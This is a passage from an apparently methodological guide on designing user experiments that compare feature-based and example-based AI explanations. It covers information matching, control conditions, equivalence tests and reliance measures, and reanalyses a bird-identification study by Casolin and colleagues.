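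One AI used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could interpret. The researchers added noise to the first so that the two were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3 and 14.5 percent. The six-feature AI's predictions would still help an ideal agent who already had people's own guesses more, reducing the average error by a further 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the other AI.

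Participants saw either no explanation, SHAP scores, or SHAP scores with some features highlighted. The researchers chose which features to highlight by applying the Shapley formula to the value that the prediction added to earlier participants' guesses, rather than to the prediction itself. The table shows how many percentage points the average error fell after participants saw the AI's prediction.

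| | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-feature AI | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Four-feature AI | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

With the six-feature AI, the highlights did significantly better than SHAP alone or no explanation, while SHAP alone did no better than no explanation. With the four-feature AI, the highlights seem to have made performance worse. Across all explanations, the AI with more to add reduced errors by 6.24 points and the other by 5.96, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.555).

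These results are less precise than they look, because the widths of the reported intervals match a calculation that treats each participant's 12 estimates as independent. The experiment also had no example-based explanations and no random highlights, which the hotel-review results show to be an important control. One could choose neighbours the same way, by retrieving past houses that people tend to misprice, but the experiment did not test whether that would work as well as highlighting features.

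Complementary value limits how much people can gain, but it doesn't reliably predict how much they will gain. Guo, Wu and colleagues also examined existing data on four tasks in which people received advice from an AI. The advice had the most complementary value in a task about art, where people also improved the most. It had the least in a task about cities, yet people improved more there than in a task about census records.

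People can make little use of an AI's prediction even when it is given without an explanation. In data on detecting deepfake videos, an AI's predictions contained about 65 percent of the available value of information, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15 percent. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgments contained only about 30 percent.

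## Designing a user experiment that compares explanation styles

An experiment on explanation styles can answer either of two questions. The first is which display leads to better decisions. A bank might ask this about two versions of its loan software, one that shows officers feature scores and one that shows them past applicants. It can test the two displays as they are. If officers decide better with the feature scores only because the scores contain more information, the bank still has a good reason to use them.

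A researcher may instead want to know whether explanation style itself matters, so that the result also applies to other banks and models. The bank's experiment cannot answer this question, because any gap between the groups could come from differences in what the displays contain. The experimenter therefore has to choose which question to answer before building the displays.

### Responding to unequal information

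An experimenter who wants to study explanation style, but whose displays contain different information, can drop the comparison, give the displays the same information, or judge each display against its own benchmark.

Experimenters can avoid false conclusions by not comparing explanation styles, and many useful questions don't require a ranking. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison et al., 2023) examined how incorrect explanations affected the decisions of 136 people identifying bird species, taking into account how much they knew about birds and how assertive the explanations were. Experimenters can study such questions within each style. But designers still have to choose a style, and without a comparison they have little evidence to guide them.

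An experiment can compare explanation styles if the displays give the same information about the model. For a loan officer who has the applicant's file and knows the three averages and that the model is linear, the SHAP scores and base value reveal as much about the model as past applicants A and B and the counterfactual applicant do, provided that the bank shows the model's score for each of these three applicants. If one group of such officers sees the SHAP display and another sees the examples, any difference in how well they predict the model's decisions would have to come from how they use the displays.

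The experimenter has to leave out the fact that A and B defaulted to get this match, because the feature scores cannot convey it. That fact may be a loan officer's best reason to look at past applicants, so a matched display can be a poor example of its style. Even with the match, the displays are still unequal for officers without that background.

An experimenter can judge each style against its own benchmark without changing the displays. Suppose people answer a yes-or-no question correctly 50 percent of the time without an explanation. An ideal reader would reach 90 percent with the feature scores and 70 percent with the examples, while real people reach 72 and 65 percent. The bank should use the feature scores, because people do 7 points better with them. But people gain only 22 of the 40 points that an ideal reader would gain from the feature scores (55 percent), compared with 15 of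 the 20 from the examples (75 percent). This suggests that they find the examples easier to use.

That conclusion depends on estimated benchmarks. If the ideal reader could really reach 80 percent with the examples, people captured only half of the available gain, and the order reverses. People may also pick up the easiest part of any display first, so they will tend to capture a larger share of the gain from a display with less information, whatever its style. Where feasible, matching the displays gives more direct evidence about style. An experimenter can also match the displays as closely as possible and use a trained predictor to measure the remaining gap.

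### What to hold equal

Even careful experimenters can overlook differences between the displays, such as whether each one uses the model. The bank could retrieve nearest neighbours by raw distance before it had trained a model, so comparing them with SHAP scores compares a search of the records with an explanation of the model. Using a distance that depends on the model reduces this difference.

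The labels on examples can reveal the model's prediction to the group that sees them. If they do, the experimenter should also tell the feature-score group the prediction. Lai and Tan avoided the problem by always showing one example of each class.

The number of items is hard to match because it is unclear what to count. Showing only applicant A would present as many values as the three SHAP scores, but it would reveal much less about the model. Experimenters usually have to match the displays on either length or content, and should report how much the displays differ on the one they didn't match.

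If one explanation comes from a good method and the other from a crude one, the experiment measures the quality of the methods instead of the effect of explanation style. Researchers often check feature scores by removing the top-scoring features and seeing whether the model's output changes, but this test does not apply to retrieved examples. Both styles can be compared on a common scale by training a predictor to answer the users' question from each kind of explanation and measuring its accuracy. The experimenter should also choose the test items before generating any explanations, because keeping only photographs with sensible-looking heatmaps would favour heatmaps.

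Reading time affects the comparison even when the content is equal. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an online study in which participants often spent little time on the explanation and did not always consider it in detail. If people skip both displays, the groups will score about the same whatever the displays contain. A fixed time limit could favor one style, since ten seconds may be enough to read three bars but not two loan files. It is better to let people take as long as they want, record the time they spend on the explanation, and report it alongside accuracy.

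Both groups need instructions on how to read their explanations. In the pilot studies by Chen and colleagues, several people misread positive SHAP scores, so a feature-score group needs to learn what the signs mean. An example group needs to learn how the system chose the examples, even though examples look easier to understand. Each group should get the same amount of practice and a short quiz on reading its own display. If one quiz is harder and the experimenter excludes everyone who fails, that group will end up with more capable participants. The experimenter can avoid this by analysing everyone who started the experiment.

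Changing a picture into text, or one chart into another, can also change the content. Collaris, Liang and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* that SHAP's waterfall and force plots convey more than a standard bar chart, for example that the scores add up. Format can matter even when the content stays the same. *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*, a summary by one of the researchers, describes a study in which 39 people received the same information about a system's training data, either as a story or as interactive questions and answers. It reports that the two formats differed in how well they equipped people to criticise the system.

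### Control conditions

An experiment that compares two explanation styles needs at least one group that sees the AI's prediction without an explanation. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) compared people who had no AI, a prediction alone, or a prediction with an explanation. Predictions tended to improve decisions with or without explanations, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations had a meaningful effect. Without the prediction-only group, the explanations might have seemed to cause the whole improvement.

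A random explanation controls for the effect of having more on the screen, which accounted for most of the heatmaps' apparent benefit in Lai and Tan's experiment. The matching control for an example-based explanation is the same number of randomly drawn cases, with the same kinds of labels.

Random examples are harder to use as a control than random highlighting. People can see that a random past applicant is nothing like the one they are judging, but they may not notice that a computer has highlighted words at random. People can also learn from random examples, because the examples contain true information. Someone who judges 20 hotel reviews, with two random labelled reviews beside each, has read 40 labelled reviews and may have learned to spot fakes. Comparing against this control therefore tests whether choosing examples for the particular input helps, but not whether examples help at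 all.

An ideal reader would never do worse with a second explanation, but people may get tired or confused. If participants do no better with both styles than with one, the second may add nothing useful, or the extra material on the screen may have cancelled its benefit. Pairing real feature scores with random examples, and real examples with random scores, helps distinguish these possibilities.

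*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes pairing an explanation with a second one that clears up likely misreadings of the first without repeating it. An experimenter who pairs explanations this way should use the same two displays in the single-style conditions. Otherwise, the combined condition will differ from them in more than one way.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
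| No AI and prediction alone | Effect of the AI's advice |
| Prediction alone and prediction with an explanation | Effect of adding the explanation |
| Random and real explanation | Effect of fitting the explanation to the input |
| One style and both styles | Net effect of adding the other style |
| One style with a random version of the other, and both styles | Effect of the added content, with the amount on screen held equal |

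### Crossing technique with format

Software for explaining models usually shows feature scores as charts and counterfactuals as sentences, so an experiment that compares them in these forms also compares charts with text.

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of explaining a tool that estimates cancer risk. They showed SHAP scores only as charts, but showed scores from a simpler method, which removes one feature at a time, as charts or as text. People said they understood and trusted the simpler method more. In direct comparisons of the displays, however, most of the evidence favoured the simpler method's text over SHAP's charts, so people may just have preferred text. A text version of SHAP would have helped to show whether they preferred the method or the format.

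*Explainability for Machine Learning Models* (Delaunay, 2024), a doctoral thesis, describes a study of three explanation techniques: feature scores from LIME, rules from Anchors, and counterfactuals. The study, later published at the 2025 CSCW conference on computer-supported cooperative work, tested each technique both as a bar chart and as a bulleted list. One set of participants judged people's risk of obesity from 15 features, and another judged defendants' risk of reoffending from 8. Each dataset had seven groups of 20 people, one for each combination of technique and format and a control group that saw no explanation, for a total of 280 people.

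Each participant judged four cases. For each, they made a prediction, rated their confidence, and then saw the AI's prediction and explanation. They picked the features they thought the AI had used, and could then revise their prediction. At the end, they filled in questionnaires about trust, understanding and satisfaction.

Delaunay scored the features that participants picked against those named in the explanation. Precision is the share of a participant's picks that were named in the explanation, and recall is the share of the named features that the participant picked. The table gives F values, which compare the variation between groups with the variation within them. Chance alone tends to produce values around 1, and asterisks mark results with p below 0.05.

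| Outcome | Dataset | Technique | Format | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Reoffending | 16.24* | 0.13 | 1.12 |
| | Obesity | 31.42* | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Recall | Reoffending | 1.58 | 3.00 | 0.74 |
| | Obesity | 6.37* | 2.85 | 4.99* |
| Change in confidence | Reoffending | 1.40 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| | Obesity | 0.12 | 8.22* | 0.26 |
| Switching to the AI's prediction | Reoffending | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
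| | Obesity | 0.38 | 0.12 | 3.55* |

Technique had a large effect on precision, and format had almost none. In the obesity data, median precision was about 0.9 with rules and above 0.5 with feature scores. With counterfactuals it was about 0.3, no better than in the control group.

The interaction for recall shows the benefit of crossing the two factors. In the obesity data, people found more of the named features when feature scores and rules appeared as text, but did better with counterfactuals as charts. An experiment that used only the conventional formats would have presented both feature scores and counterfactuals in the format that led to lower recall.

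The design separates technique from format, but the explanations still name different numbers of features. For one patient, the feature-score display named five, the rule three and the counterfactual two. If someone ignored the explanation and picked 5 of the 15 features at random, their precision would average 33, 20 and 13 percent, respectively. The low precision with counterfactuals may therefore partly reflect their shorter lists, although list length cannot explain why rules did better than feature scores. Recall does not have this problem, because random picking would find a third of the named features on average in every case.

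Both measures also test only whether people could identify what the explanation included. Delaunay suggests "what if" questions would test deeper understanding and might suit counterfactuals better.

Some of the weaker results may be due to chance. Delaunay's tables contain 108 F values, nine with p below 0.05, and about five would be expected if nothing had any effect. The precision results are too strong to dismiss as chance. The conclusion that charts increase trust is less secure, since format had a significant effect in only one of six tests on trust measures. Delaunay also concludes that explanations increase trust, but the choice of technique had no significant overall effect on any trust measure in either dataset.

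### Choosing the outcome

Many experiments measure forward simulation, in which participants guess the model's output, because the correct answer is always known and the task needs no expertise. But a loan officer already sees the model's output and has to decide whether to follow it.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results on a proxy task, where people predict the AI's decision from the explanation, carry over to the actual task, where people make decisions with the AI's help. They ran two online experiments and an in-person study in which people thought aloud. Results on the proxy task did not predict results on the actual task. People's ratings of trust and preference during the actual task also did not predict how well they performed on it.

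The explanation style that better helps people predict a model's output can still lead to worse decisions. In a hypothetical case, a model is right about 80 of 100 applicants, and people can predict its output for 90 applicants with feature scores but only 75 with examples. When officers make real decisions, the software shows them the model's output, so they no longer need to predict it and only need to spot its 20 errors. With feature scores, they reject 3 wrong predictions and 1 right one, so they make 82 correct decisions. With examples, they reject 10 wrong predictions and 4 right ones, so they make 86 correct decisions.

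Forward simulation is still the right outcome to measure when an auditor needs to predict what a model will do, but using it as a substitute for decision accuracy is a mistake.

Reliance is how far a person's final decision follows the AI's advice, measured against the decision they made before seeing it. The experimenter therefore has to ask for a decision before showing the advice. Delaunay did this and measured how often people who had disagreed with the AI switched to its answer. Switching is good only when the AI is right, so an experimenter should report the rate separately for correct and incorrect advice.

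To measure whether an explanation style helps people reject the AI's mistakes, the experiment must include enough incorrect advice. If the AI is right on 18 of 20 items, participants have only two chances to reject a mistake. The experimenter can include more errors, but participants who notice them may trust the AI less than they would in normal use.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) evaluates reliance by its effect on people's payoff instead of by how often they accept advice. Applied to Lai and Tan's experiment, this approach suggests that the design was poorly suited to studying whether people and the AI complement each other, because the AI consistently outperformed the people. An experimenter who wants explanations to help people judge advice needs a task in which people sometimes make better decisions than the AI.

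Preferences are easy to collect, but they combine reactions to an explanation's format with reactions to its content. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), a study of explanations for bird identification, participants liked prototypes best of four explanation types. They tended to prefer prototypes to concepts partly because prototypes were visual, and partly because prototypes showed where the relevant parts of the bird were in the photograph, while concept explanations only listed the parts.

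People's reports of how well they understood are also a poor measure of how well they did. Delaunay found no correlation between reported understanding and precision or recall. When Delaunay asked people in the control group what was good and bad about the explanation, some did not seem to notice that they had not received one.

Preference is worth measuring, since people may refuse to use a display they dislike. But the experimenter should choose one main outcome in advance, based on what users will do with the explanation. Otherwise, with four outcomes and several groups, one style is likely to score better on at least one outcome by chance.

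### Testing for equivalence

A non-significant difference does not show that two explanation styles work equally well, although experimenters often conclude that it does. A significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that there is no difference. Data from a small or noisy experiment usually won't, even if the difference is large. Delaunay's three questionnaires showed no significant differences between techniques or formats, but people may still have trusted or understood them differently.

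An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is too large to ignore. The experimenter first fixes a margin $\delta$, the smallest difference that would matter. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests, then checks separately whether the data rule out a difference of $-\delta$ or lower and a difference of $+\delta$ or higher. Drug regulators use it to decide whether a generic medicine is close enough to the original. If $d$ is the observed difference and $SE$ its standard error, the styles pass when

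$$\frac{d + \delta}{SE} > t \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\delta - d}{SE} > t$$

where $t$ is the critical value for a one-sided test, about 1.65 in large samples at the 5 percent level. This is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$.

Suppose one group's average accuracy is 1 percentage point higher than the other's, the standard deviation between people is 12 points, and the margin is 4 points. The conclusion then depends on the size of the groups:

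| People per group | 90% interval for the difference | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 4 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −5.4 to 7.4 | no | no |
| 200 | −1.0 to 3.0 | no | yes |
| 2,000 | 0.4 to 1.6 | yes | yes |

The experiment is inconclusive with 20 people per group, but with 2,000 it shows a real difference that is too small to matter. If we treat every judgment as independent, the 90 percent interval for the difference between Lai and Tan's heatmaps and examples runs from about 0.2 to 5.4 points, so they would fail an equivalence test even with a margin of 5 points.

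The equivalence margin should come from the decision the experiment is meant to inform. If an officer takes a minute longer to read about past applicants than to read feature scores, and only an accuracy gain of at least 4 points would justify that minute, the margin should be 4 points. The experimenter has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because any two displays can be called equivalent if the margin is wide enough.

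The margin must also be well below the benefit of having an explanation. If feature scores improve accuracy by only 4 points over the prediction alone, a useless display could be judged equivalent to them under a margin of 4 points. Researchers comparing a new drug with an established one often allow the new drug to lose at most half of the established drug's benefit, and the same rule would be sensible here.

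Narrower margins require more participants. With a standard deviation of 12 points and no true difference, an experimenter needs about 155 people per group for an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence within a margin of 4 points, and about 617 for a margin of 2. Having each participant use every style reduces the noise, since people differ a good deal in ability. Goedhart, Birbil, Faisal and their co-authors (2026) used such a design to compare no explanation, feature importance scores and two kinds of counterfactual. But what people learn about a model from one style can help them with the next, so the experimenter should vary the order and, if possible, use a different model for each style.

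Two styles can also pass an equivalence test because participants ignored both. To rule this out, the experiment should show that at least one style improves the same outcome compared with showing the prediction alone. Equal averages can also hide opposite effects. If feature scores raise participants' accuracy by 6 points when the AI is right and lower it by 6 when the AI is wrong, they will appear to have no effect in a test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions. The experimenter should therefore test for equivalence separately on correct and incorrect predictions, which requires still more data.

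### Several methods and many items

An experiment with LIME and one retrieval method compares only those two methods, and the results of Chen and colleagues suggest that replacing LIME with SHAP could reverse the result. Example-based methods also differ in their effects on users. *EUCA* describes a study by Cai and colleagues of 1,150 people who used an online drawing game. Similar examples made participants feel they understood the AI better and think it more capable, but counterfactual examples did not always have these effects, because they exposed the AI's limitations.

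If an experiment tests only one method of each explanation style, adding participants will not show whether a difference comes from the style or from the methods chosen. Suppose that feature-based and example-based explanations are equally good on average, but methods within each style vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. The true difference between one method picked from each style will typically be about 7 points in either direction. A larger experiment would measure that difference more precisely and make the wrong conclusion about style look more certain. With four methods per style, the typical difference between the averages falls to about 3.5 points.

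Test items cause the same problem, because people's errors cluster on particular cases. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) lists the birds for which people most often accepted an AI's wrong answer. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, 21 users accepted a California gull as a western gull, while 13 made the next most common mistake. In an experiment with four items, as in Delaunay's study, one such bird would account for a quarter of each participant's score. If a heatmap highlighted the one marking that distinguishes the two gulls, feature-based explanations would seem better in general.

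An experimenter can keep the result from depending on a few particular items by drawing items at random from a large pool and giving different participants different items. The analysis should then treat participants, items and explanation methods as samples from larger populations, for example with a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much of the variation comes from each. The confidence interval for the difference between styles will be wider than one based on participants alone, because it includes uncertainty about how the difference would change with other methods and items.

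## A bird-identification experiment that tried to hold information equal

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compared feature-based and example-based explanations while trying to give each group the same information about the model. The experiment also included a group that saw the AI's answer without an explanation and a group that saw both styles together. The AI it used was often wrong.

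### Twelve photographs and five wrong answers

The 274 participants identified birds in photographs from CUB, a dataset with about 60 training photographs per species. Because the researchers did not expect participants to know much about birds, they supplied a reference photograph of each species. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the four groups, and everyone had to pass a short quiz on the instructions before starting.

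In each of 12 trials, participants named the bird, saw the AI's answer with or without an explanation, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right on 7 of the 12 photographs, or 58 percent. The researchers chose this rate to match people's accuracy in pilot studies, and told participants only that the AI was about as accurate as an average person doing the task.

This was a good choice because it gave everyone five chances to reject a mistake. In the earlier bird study, *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, the AI was much more accurate than many participants, so those participants would have done well by following it whatever the explanation.

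In a second part, participants saw four new photographs and had to predict the AI's answer to each. Everyone judged the same 12 photographs in the first part and the same four in the second, in random order.

### Matching the displays

The feature-based explanation was a SHAP heatmap over the photograph. The example-based explanation showed participants the two training photographs most similar to the input, which ExMatchina found by comparing activations in the network's last convolutional layer. Both methods use the internals of the same network.

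The researchers also left the species labels off the examples, because heatmaps have none. Finally, they applied SHAP to the two neighbours and checked whether it highlighted the same features as in the original photograph. The paper shows one such comparison, with coloured ovals around the features that all three photographs share. Casolin and colleagues argue from this similarity that the heatmaps and the examples contain approximately the same relevant information about how the AI classified the bird. The combined explanation used the same highlighted neighbours.

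The first two steps remove real differences between the displays. The overlap check is weaker, partly because it was a visual comparison without a control. Heatmaps of birds tend to look alike. *SUNY* (2023), which introduces a different heatmap method, shows examples from the same dataset where the highlighted regions are similar across species of the same family. A gull's heatmap might therefore match that of a randomly chosen gull about as well as that of its nearest neighbour.

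A more basic problem is that participants in the example group saw the three neighbouring photographs without highlights. If all three birds have a red head and black wings, a participant cannot tell which feature the network used. The researchers needed the network to draw the highlights, and with it they could have drawn them on the original photograph without any neighbours. Shared highlights are therefore evidence that the network treats the photographs alike, but not that a person could work out the heatmap from the examples.

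People may not even try to work it out. Participants in *Help Me Help the AI* found plain example photographs intuitive but uninformative.

Examples also contain content that a heatmap does not, such as a view of a wing that is hidden in the original photograph. Casolin and colleagues mention that examples may contain extra uninformative content that affects how people engage with them, but another view of the species is useful to someone trying to identify a bird. When both neighbours belong to the species the AI named, the participant gets two extra reference photographs of that species and no extra ones of its rivals. This could make the AI's answer more convincing whether it is right or wrong.

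### A quantitative overlap check

Measuring the overlap would be straightforward. Comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel would not work, because a bird may face left in one photograph and right in another. But CUB records the positions of 15 body parts, such as the beak and the crown, so a researcher can add up the SHAP scores around each part and convert them into shares of the total. The overlap between two photographs is then

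$$\text{overlap} = \sum_{p} \min(s_p,\, t_p)$$

where $s_p$ and $t_p$ are the shares of part $p$ in the two heatmaps.

Suppose the heatmap of the original photograph gives 50 percent to the head, 30 percent to the wings and 20 percent to the belly, and the heatmap of its nearest neighbour gives them 45, 35 and 20 percent. The overlap is 45 + 30 + 20 = 95 percent. But if a randomly chosen bird has shares of 40, 30 and 30 percent, its overlap with the original is 40 + 30 + 20 = 90 percent, so most of the match has nothing to do with the choice of neighbour.

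The check needs random photographs as controls, some from the same species, some from other species in the same family, and some from the whole dataset. If the nearest neighbours match no better than random photographs of the same species, they add no information about this prediction beyond the species. All the heatmaps should explain the network's score for the same species. The researcher should also compare positive and negative scores separately, because a wing may count for a species in one photograph and against it in another.

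Even a high overlap would not show what a reader can learn from unmarked photographs. It would help to train a predictor to estimate the body-part shares from the original photograph and its unmarked neighbours, as long as the baselines included both the original alone and random photographs of the same species. A simpler test would be to ask people in both groups which part of the bird the AI relied on.

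### Measuring reliance from two answers

Participants answered both before and after seeing the AI's advice because someone who ends up with the same wrong answer as the AI may have been persuaded by it or may have made the same mistake independently. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used the two answers to define a pair of measures:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{first answer wrong, AI right, final answer right}}{\text{first answer wrong, AI right}}$$

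$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{first answer right, AI wrong, final answer right}}{\text{first answer right, AI wrong}}$$

Relative AI reliance is the share of initial mistakes that a person corrects when the AI has the right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of initial right answers that a person keeps when the AI is wrong. Both measures leave out cases where the person's first answer matched the AI's, since these don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. The two measures have to be read together, because someone who always adopts the AI's answer scores 100 percent on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, while someone who never changes their answer scores the reverse.

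The procedure is now common. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 asked for a decision both before and after the advice, and about half used these two measures. They found little consensus on which measures are valid across tasks.

One disadvantage of asking people to commit first is that it may change how they respond to advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that people may anchor on their first answer, and note that in many real decisions people don't make an independent judgment before getting the AI's advice. For example, a birdwatcher using an identification app may see its suggestion immediately and follow it more readily than participants did in this experiment.

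Schemmer and colleagues pooled all participants' answers before calculating the two measures. Casolin and colleagues calculated the measures for each participant and then averaged them. They explain why with an example of two participants and two photographs, in which the AI is right about both photographs.

| | Participant A | Participant B | Pooled AI reliance | Average of the two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
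| Scenario 1 | one mistake, not corrected | one mistake, corrected | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scenario 2 | one mistake, not corrected | two mistakes, both corrected | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.5 |

In both scenarios, A never follows the AI and B always does. The pooled figure rises from 0.5 to 0.67 only because B made an extra mistake and so counts twice. Casolin and colleagues say that less able participants push the pooled figure up, but the direction depends on how those participants respond to advice. If A had made the extra mistake instead, the pooled figure would have fallen to 0.33.

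Averaging across participants also has a drawback, because each person's AI reliance is calculated from few decisions. The AI was right on only seven photographs, and participants were initially wrong on about 40 percent of photographs, so a typical person had about three mistakes that the AI could correct. One different decision could change that person's AI reliance by 33 percentage points, and someone with one such mistake counts as much as someone with six.

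Some participants also have no score. Casolin and colleagues assign them 50 percent, and say the problem arises when a person's first answers all match the AI's. It also arises when a person starts out right on all seven photographs that the AI gets right, even if the two disagree on the other five, because there are no mistakes for the AI to correct. Assigning 50 percent pulls every group's average towards that figure, which tends to shrink the differences between groups.

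### Accuracy and reliance in the four groups

| Shown with the AI's answer | First accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) | Change (points) | AI reliance (%) | Self-reliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 59.7 | 66.9 | 7.2 | 41.1 | 88.8 |
| Heatmap | 61.4 | 65.5 | 4.1 | 33.1 | 83.7 |
| Two examples | 58.1 | 65.4 | 7.3 | 49.0 | 79.3 |
| Both styles | 57.8 | 63.4 | 5.5 | 50.4 | 72.7 |

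All four groups became more accurate after seeing the AI's answers, but the group without explanations had the highest final accuracy, and none of the explanations clearly made the improvement larger. Confidence also rose by nearly the same amount in every group, between 0.18 and 0.21 points on a five-point scale.

The reliance measures did differ between groups. AI reliance was 16.6 points higher in the two example groups combined than in the heatmap group. Self-reliance in the combined example groups was 12.8 points lower than in the group without explanations, but not significantly lower than in the heatmap group.

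These contrasts mix the effect of examples with the effect of showing both styles. The paper does not report the group sizes, but its test statistics imply 65 people without explanations, 71 with heatmaps, 70 with examples and 68 with both. These sizes make it possible to compare the heatmap-only and example-only groups directly. AI reliance was 15.9 points higher with examples than with heatmaps (95 percent interval 6 to 26), and self-reliance was 4.4 points lower (from 13 lower to 5 higher). This is fairly good evidence that people corrected more of their mistakes with examples than with heatmaps, but little evidence about whether they also gave up more right answers. The intervals are not adjusted for multiple comparisons, and Casolin and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory.

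The group shown both explanation styles had the lowest self-reliance. Bao, Baumler and colleagues report a similar pattern in *Who's the Author?*, where 95 people judged who had written a text. Showing both styles increased over-reliance on the AI and reduced self-reliance.

Casolin and colleagues also split participants by whether their first answers were at least as accurate as the AI's. The differences in reliance appeared only among the more accurate participants. On the harder photographs, the less accurate participants seemed to gain most from examples, while the more accurate ones seemed to do worse with any explanation than without one. None of these differences in accuracy was significant.

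### Better judgement or more switching

Higher AI reliance with lower self-reliance could simply mean people adopted the AI's answer more often, whether or not it was right. To see whether examples also helped people judge the advice, one can compare how often they changed a wrong answer after correct advice with how often they gave up a right answer after incorrect advice (100 percent minus self-reliance).

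| Shown with the AI's answer | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Right answers given up (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 41.1 | 11.2 | 29.9 |
| Heatmap | 33.1 | 16.3 | 16.8 |
| Two examples | 49.0 | 20.7 | 28.3 |
| Both styles | 50.4 | 27.3 | 23.1 |

Compared with no explanation, examples increased corrections by 7.9 points and lost answers by 9.5 points, which suggests that people switched answers more often without judging better. Compared with heatmaps, examples increased corrections by much more than lost answers. This may be because heatmaps made people's judgement worse rather than because examples improved it, since the gap between corrections and lost answers was no larger with examples than with no explanation.

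The 11.5-point difference between the gap for examples and the gap for heatmaps is also uncertain. If AI reliance and self-reliance were unrelated across participants, its 95 percent interval would run from about −2 to 25. The interval would be narrower if, as seems likely, people who switch readily tend to score high on AI reliance and low on self-reliance, but the paper does not report how the two measures are related.

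A large gap does not by itself show that people can judge advice. The group without explanations, which got only the AI's answer, had the largest gap. People are often less sure of their answer when it is wrong, so someone who follows the AI whenever they feel unsure will correct many mistakes and give up few right answers without assessing the advice. Random assignment makes it fair to compare gaps between groups, but the size of any one gap partly reflects how well people can tell when their own answers are wrong.

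Schemmer and colleagues faced the same question in an experiment where people judged hotel reviews. Highlighting important words raised AI reliance from 29.6 to 38.9 percent, and the drop in self-reliance from 71.9 to 69.5 percent was not significant. They argue that people had not simply followed the AI more often, because that would have lowered self-reliance significantly. By the same reasoning, the lower self-reliance in the bird experiment suggests that people with examples did follow the AI more often.

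However, the reasoning relies too much on a non-significant result. Schemmer and colleagues' test statistic implies that self-reliance could have fallen by as much as 10 points, about as much as AI reliance rose, so their data do not rule out that people simply switched to the AI's answer more often.

A better approach is to test whether an explanation affects people differently when the advice is right than when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does this for explanations in words. The explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect advice. The paper therefore warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

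The bird data would allow the same test, which could also include a case that both reliance measures omit. In a task with many species, a participant and the AI can give different wrong answers. Switching to the AI's answer then doesn't lower accuracy, but it still shows a willingness to follow bad advice. Delaunay measured the rate of switching, which includes such cases. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this rate the switch fraction and uses it alongside the two reliance measures. Reporting the rate separately for right and wrong advice would show more directly whether examples made people more selective.

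### How extra switching can leave accuracy unchanged

The reliance figures also explain why examples hardly changed accuracy compared with no explanation. Suppose participants' first answers were equally accurate whether the AI was right or wrong. On the seven photographs with correct advice, a participant shown examples would start with about 2.9 wrong answers and correct 1.4 of them. On the five with wrong advice, the participant would start with about 2.9 right answers and abandon 0.6 of them. Without an explanation, the participant would correct 1.2 answers and abandon 0.3. Examples would therefore add about 0.3 corrections and 0.3 lost answers per person, which cancel out.

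This estimate gives improvements of 7.0 points with examples and 6.9 without an explanation, close to the actual 7.3 and 7.2. The same calculation applies to an AI with a different accuracy if people's first answers and switching rates stay the same.

| AI right on | No explanation | Heatmap | Two examples | Both styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 1.1 | −2.4 | −1.2 | −3.4 |
| 7 of 12 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
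| 10 of 12 | 12.7 | 9.0 | 15.1 | 15.1 |

With a better AI, people shown examples would be more accurate than people shown no explanation, and with a worse AI they would be less accurate, though people would probably notice a very good or very bad AI and adjust. Still, the tie in accuracy between examples and no explanation depends on the AI being right 58 percent of the time, and it hides a difference in behaviour that would matter in other settings.

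Schoeffer and colleagues derive the general rule for yes-or-no decisions. If people cannot tell good advice from bad and follow a share $A$ of it, their expected accuracy is

$$(1 - p) + (2p - 1)A$$

where $p$ is the AI's accuracy. When $p$ is 58 percent, following 10 points more of the advice raises accuracy by only 1.7 points, compared with 7.4 points for Lai and Tan's hotel-review model. The bird task had more than two possible answers, so the formula does not apply to it exactly.

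### Predicting the AI's answers

The second part of the experiment tested forward simulation. The researchers called an explanation high-quality if both neighbours belonged to the species that the AI named, and low-quality if only one did. They gave the heatmap for the same photograph the same rating. They used four photographs, one for each combination of high or low explanation quality and a right or wrong answer from the AI.

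When the AI was wrong and the explanation was high-quality, the groups with examples were 33.6 points (plus or minus 21.0) more accurate than the heatmap group at predicting the AI's answer. When the AI was right and the explanation was low-quality, they were 29.1 points (plus or minus 23.9) less accurate.

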